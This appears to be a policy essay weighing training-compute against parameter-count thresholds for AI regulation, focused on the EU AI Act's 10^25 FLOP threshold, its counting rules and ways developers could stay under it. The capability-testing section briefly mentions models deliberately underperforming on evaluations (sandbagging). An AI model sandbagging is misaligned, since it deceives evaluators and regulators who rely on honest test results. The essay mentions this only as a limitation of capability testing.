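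Parameter count is easier to determine before training. The model's design fixes it exactly, while an estimate of compute also depends on how much data the developer ends up using. If a company plans to train a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, it expects to use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the systemic-risk threshold. If it later extends the training to 18 trillion tokens, the total rises to 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the company has to notify the Commission, even though the parameter count hasn't changed.

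Because of this uncertainty, the Commission expects providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute. The timing argument is therefore a good reason to prefer compute to capability tests, which require a trained model, but not to parameter count.

### Capability and cost

Heim and Koessler describe a chain of correlations between compute and risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the right answers. Models with lower loss tend to perform better at useful tasks, and more capable models can do more damage if people misuse them. Because none of these correlations is perfect, Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

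Parameter count is an even cruder measure of capability than training compute. Some of Hooker's examples show this, although Hooker uses them to argue against relying on compute. Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters, and Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best scores for models with fewer than 13 billion parameters roughly doubled in two years, from an average of 39% to 77%.

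These comparisons sort models by parameter count, not by training compute. Epoch AI lists 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 3 8B, about 30% more than Meta used to train the original Llama with 65.2 billion parameters. Some of the progress of small models therefore comes from longer training, which a compute threshold takes into account. The rest comes from better data and methods, which neither measure reflects. Hooker's examples are strong evidence against parameter thresholds but weaker evidence against compute thresholds.

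Compute also separates newer models from older ones more clearly than parameter count does. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models of 2026, has 16 times as many. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, and at that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in six years.

Legislators often want to spare small companies, and a compute threshold also suits that aim because developers pay for compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a training run costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, using a price assumption they call rather optimistic. By contrast, a threshold of 500 billion parameters would cover DeepSeek-V3 but miss Llama 3.1 405B, which took more than ten times as much compute to train.

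The link between compute and cost weakens over time, because the compute that a dollar buys from AI chips had been doubling every 2.1 years. If that rate continued, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $3 million by the end of 2026. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers increasingly small companies.

### Resistance to manipulation

A developer who avoids a compute threshold by using less training compute usually gets a worse model. This is Heim and Koessler's main reason for thinking compute thresholds are hard to circumvent, and it applies much less to parameter count. A developer can reduce the count by pruning a finished model, as they point out, or by training a smaller model for longer.

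Suppose a law covered models with at least 10 billion parameters. A company planning to train a dense model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens could instead train one with 9 billion parameters on 13.3 trillion tokens. Training compute would stay at about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP and performance would probably be similar, but the law would no longer cover the model. A compute threshold would treat the two designs alike.

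Developers can still get around a compute threshold. The Biden order's lower threshold applied to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, and Hooker noted that a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total. Distillation is a more general workaround. Heim and Koessler regard efficiency gains as natural progress rather than evasion, but a company can choose distillation to stay below a threshold. How well that works depends on what the law counts toward the threshold.

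### How the EU counts training compute

The annex to the Commission's guidelines uses two definitions of training compute. For the threshold of 10²³ FLOP, providers count only the compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. For the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, they count cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

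| Use of compute | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Main training run and fine-tuning | yes |
| Generating artificial training data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded output | yes |
| Generating artificial training data that is publicly accessible | no |
| Training models whose weights the provider combines or reuses | yes |
| Training the larger model from which a distilled model learns | no |
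| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score outputs during training | no |
| Testing the finished model | no |
| Research that improves later training only through what the staff learn | no |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | no |

To illustrate the rules on distillation, suppose a company trains a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It then uses this model to generate 5 trillion tokens of text, keeps the text private, and adds it to 10 trillion other tokens to train a model with 8 billion parameters.

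| Step | FLOP | Counts towards the small model's total? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the large model | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | no |
| Writing 5 trillion tokens (2 × 400 billion × 5 trillion) | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | yes |
| Training the small model (6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion) | 7.2 × 10²³ | yes |

The small model's total is 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the threshold. If the large model's training counted, the total would be four times the threshold.

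Writing the text makes up most of the small model's total, so the model's classification can depend on how much output the company discards. If the company had generated 15 trillion tokens and kept only the best third, the writing alone would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and put the small model in the upper tier. On a literal reading, the company could also reduce the total to 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP by publishing the text. The Commission excludes public artificial data because a provider may not be able to tell it from other public data, but that reason does not apply to a company that wrote the data itself.

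The guidelines give no reason for excluding the larger model's training. One reason may be that a provider whose model learns from another company's model often can't find out how much compute was used to train that larger model. This doesn't explain why the exclusion also covers a provider's own models.

Providers may estimate compute from the hardware or the model's design, and must document their assumptions. In their best judgement, the estimate should be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If a provider estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵. For estimates between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. The duty to notify depends on the estimate itself, so a provider that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP need not notify the Commission but must watch its compute closely.

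Heim and Koessler argued for counting only the compute used in the main training run. They said that research on the relationship between compute and performance covers only that stage, that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the compute and rarely more than 14%, and that many companies may fine-tune the same model repeatedly. The Commission's broader rule is harder to apply, but it includes reasoning training, which follows the main run and teaches a model to work through problems step by step. A parameter count does not reflect this extra training.

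Hooker had complained a year earlier that laws did not specify how to count training compute. The annex to the guidelines also covers two of the cases Hooker raised, sparse models and models made by averaging the weights of others. It does not cover a third, products in which several models work in sequence. Since the rules refer to a single model, a provider would presumably assess each one separately, even if the combination is much more capable.

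### The case against compute

Developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute, and rules for counting compute cannot solve that problem. Hooker attributes much of the recent progress to better data and to techniques that add little or no training compute, such as distillation, giving models software tools and letting them handle longer texts. A new design could also change altogether how performance depends on compute, as transformers did for language. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

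Compute spent after training creates a related problem. A model can often give better answers if it reasons at length or makes several attempts and selects the best. Hooker cites research estimating gains of 5 to 20 times from some of these methods, and Heim and Koessler treat such a gain as equivalent to multiplying training compute by the same factor. On this estimate, a model trained with between 5 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP that uses these methods could match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP without them. Models above the threshold can also use these methods, so they may keep their lead, but the threshold no longer corresponds to the same level of ability.

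*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes this as a threat to the whole approach. It also notes that gains level off unless researchers find ways to use the extra compute. Giving 100,000 times as much compute per answer to a model as capable as GPT-4 might waste most of that compute. A law could add the compute used for answers to the total, but whether it covered a model would then depend on how people used the model as well as how its developer made it.

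Parameter count is no better as a measure of what such a model can do, because it stays the same however long the model reasons. It does affect the price of that reasoning. With 10¹⁶ FLOP, a dense model with 8 billion parameters can produce about 625,000 tokens of reasoning, but one with 405 billion can produce only about 12,000. The smaller model can make many more attempts for the same money, which is another reason a minimum parameter count is a poor test of danger.

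*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers can reuse existing models. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the main training run, so a company that starts from someone else's weights can obtain a capable model with little additional compute. Distillation may also let developers stay below the thresholds. The EU rule on reused weights solves part of this problem by counting the original training compute, but the US thresholds cover such models less consistently.

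A single threshold also treats different kinds of model unequally. Hooker notes that a multilingual model needs more compute to match a single-language model in that language, so a company serving many languages may cross a threshold without having built a more dangerous model. Biological models need much less compute. At least one, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded the executive order's biological threshold of 10²³ operations sixfold without appearing to pose a clearly greater risk than earlier models, which suggests that the threshold was too low.

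Heim and Koessler accept much of this but reject Hooker's conclusion. They think regulators should use a compute threshold as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, then use tests and risk assessments to decide what safeguards a developer needs. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar distinction. If a law only requires companies to register, a poorly chosen threshold creates unnecessary paperwork for some of them, but restrictions on releasing a model need a more careful weighing of costs and benefits.

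This answer works well for reporting requirements such as those in the Biden order. It is less complete for the EU, where crossing 10²⁵ FLOP also triggers the upper-tier safety duties, which apply even while a provider contests the classification. The filter also misses models below the threshold, so Hooker's objection about small but capable models remains.

One proposed remedy is effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better methods. If a new technique achieves the same result with a quarter of the operations, a model trained with it using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have an effective compute of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the adjustment depends on how performance is measured, and researchers have not agreed on a measure. Heim and Koessler consider the idea promising but advise against using it in regulation for now.

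### The ageing threshold of 10²⁵

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting the classification. The Commission planned to brief governments that September. An internal note of early 2026 made reviewing the threshold a priority, but in April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update. The threshold was unchanged when enforcement began in August.

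Epoch AI's latest detailed count, which runs to mid-2025, includes 33 publicly disclosed models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might be above it. The number has almost certainly grown a good deal since. The count covers models worldwide, whether or not their developers offer them in the EU.

Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶ FLOP, would have removed most of these models. Epoch AI gives a compute figure for 25 of the 33, and only two of those, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, are above that level. Two models from the French company Mistral, at 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have dropped out, which helps explain the French position.

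Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would bring only brief relief. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. In its most cautious scenario, the number reaches only 61 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above the existing threshold by the end of 2028. Both forecasts date from the first half of 2025 and depend on continued investment.

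Whether 10²⁵ is too low depends on the purpose of the upper tier. If the tier is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day, the threshold should rise as those models use more compute. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 46 times the threshold. If the tier is meant to cover models that reach a given level of danger, the threshold should fall, because better methods let developers reach that level with less compute. Heim and Koessler describe both pressures and do not think either always outweighs the other. They add that society may learn to cope with a given ability, which would be a reason to lower the threshold more slowly or to raise it.

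The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which supports raising the threshold above 10²⁵. The safety argument for keeping it there is that a model does not become less dangerous when a rival releases a better one. The Commission could partly satisfy both sides by raising the threshold and designating particular models below it, but it does not appear to have used its designation power so far.

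A threshold could also move automatically. Hooker proposes tying it to a percentile of the models released each year, and Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the compute of the largest model. Epoch AI's central projection is that about 11 notable models released in 2030 will be trained with more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest training run. A regulator could manage that many. But a company planning a model would have to know how much compute its rivals had used, and many keep this secret, so the authorities would have to publish a figure in advance. This would bring back some of the delay the automatic rule was meant to avoid.

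US export controls show what can happen when updates lag. In the 1990s the government defined supercomputers by how many theoretical operations they could perform per second. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that ordinary computers soon got so fast that officials had to revise the threshold repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and the controls were ineffective at best for several years.

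A parameter threshold would not have avoided this problem. Small models become more capable as methods improve, and Heim and Koessler expect parameter and compute thresholds to need updating about equally often.

### Where parameter count does better

Anyone can download an open-weight model and count its parameters, but training compute can't be determined from the weights in the same way. Heim and Koessler point out that cloud companies can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the details of the model, but this check is weaker when a developer owns its data centres, and the public does not see the records in either case.

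Outsiders' estimates of training compute involve a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates on its list as highly precise and calls ten speculative. Where developers disclose too little, it often infers compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model estimated at 10²⁵ FLOP could easily have used half or twice as much. Such estimates are also of little use for testing whether compute predicts performance, since they are based on the assumption that it does.

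When a model's training compute is unknown, its size can help show whether it exceeds a threshold. Epoch AI could not calculate the compute of OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, but judged that they were probably below 10²⁵ FLOP because they are small.

Parameter count is also more directly related than training compute to the hardware needed to run a copy of a model. If two dense models took the same compute to train, a thief could run the smaller one on cheaper equipment.

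This suggests that a law about the spread of dangerous models would cover models below a size threshold rather than above it. The models of most concern would combine a dangerous ability with a parameter count low enough to run on ordinary hardware. None of the texts in the table uses parameter count this way. A drafter who did so would also need to account for numerical precision.

### Parameter count as a backup

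*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* considers compute the best of the technical measures, with parameter count as a possible backup.

If the EU presumed systemic risk above either 10²⁵ FLOP or 400 billion total parameters, the parameter threshold would bring in DeepSeek-V3, which used only about a third of the threshold compute but became the basis for later reasoning models. It would also bring in any sparse model with enough experts, however little its developer had trained it. It would still miss the distilled model with 8 billion parameters, the kind that critics of compute thresholds worry about most. The parameter threshold is less useful as a backup because, like the compute threshold, it misses small models that learned from large ones.

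Parameter count works better as a way of deciding whom to question. The largest training set on the Commission's reference list has 36 trillion tokens. With that much data, a dense model reaches the systemic-risk threshold at

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁰

or about 46 billion parameters. An official looking through open-weight models whose developers have not disclosed their compute could start with those above 46 billion and ask for the missing figure. Sparse models would need the same check on their active parameters. The cut-off would have to fall as training sets grow, to about 17 billion parameters if developers began to use 100 trillion tokens. A mistake at this stage would cost a company a letter from the AI Office, whereas a mistake in a legal definition could impose years of duties or remove them.

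### Testing capabilities instead

Some critics would prefer to judge models by what they can do. Hooker recommends an index of several performance measures instead of relying on compute alone. A definition based on capabilities would use parameters and compute only as evidence of what a model can do. It would cover a dangerous small model and leave out a large but harmless one, and better training methods would not make it obsolete.

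The main difficulty is measuring what a model can do. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's answers, and that failing a test does not prove that a model lacks an ability. A company could choose favourable tests or train its model to do badly. Models might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. By contrast, a developer could make 10²⁶ operations look like 10²⁴ only by falsifying its records.

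Regulators also need people who can run the tests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that until government agencies can evaluate AI risks to a high standard, compute and cost may be the only workable proxies. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that outside evaluators are still developing their methods and may be inconsistent at first, and it plans to take this into account in enforcement.

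The EU already considers both compute and capability, since crossing its compute threshold only creates a presumption about what a model can do. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. The Commission could therefore give test results more weight as its expertise grows, without waiting for a new law.

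*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes another option, which is to regulate unfamiliar models until officials understand their abilities and risks. US chemicals law works similarly, with an official list of known substances and a licence requirement for anything new. But the law would need either an official decision on each new AI model or a proxy to determine which ones were unfamiliar.

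Heim and Koessler argue that capability thresholds should not replace compute thresholds, because the two apply at different stages. A company can estimate compute while planning a training run, but officials can test the model only once it exists. If a law relied only on tests, officials would have no results to act on before training began, when a developer still has time to secure its computers against theft.
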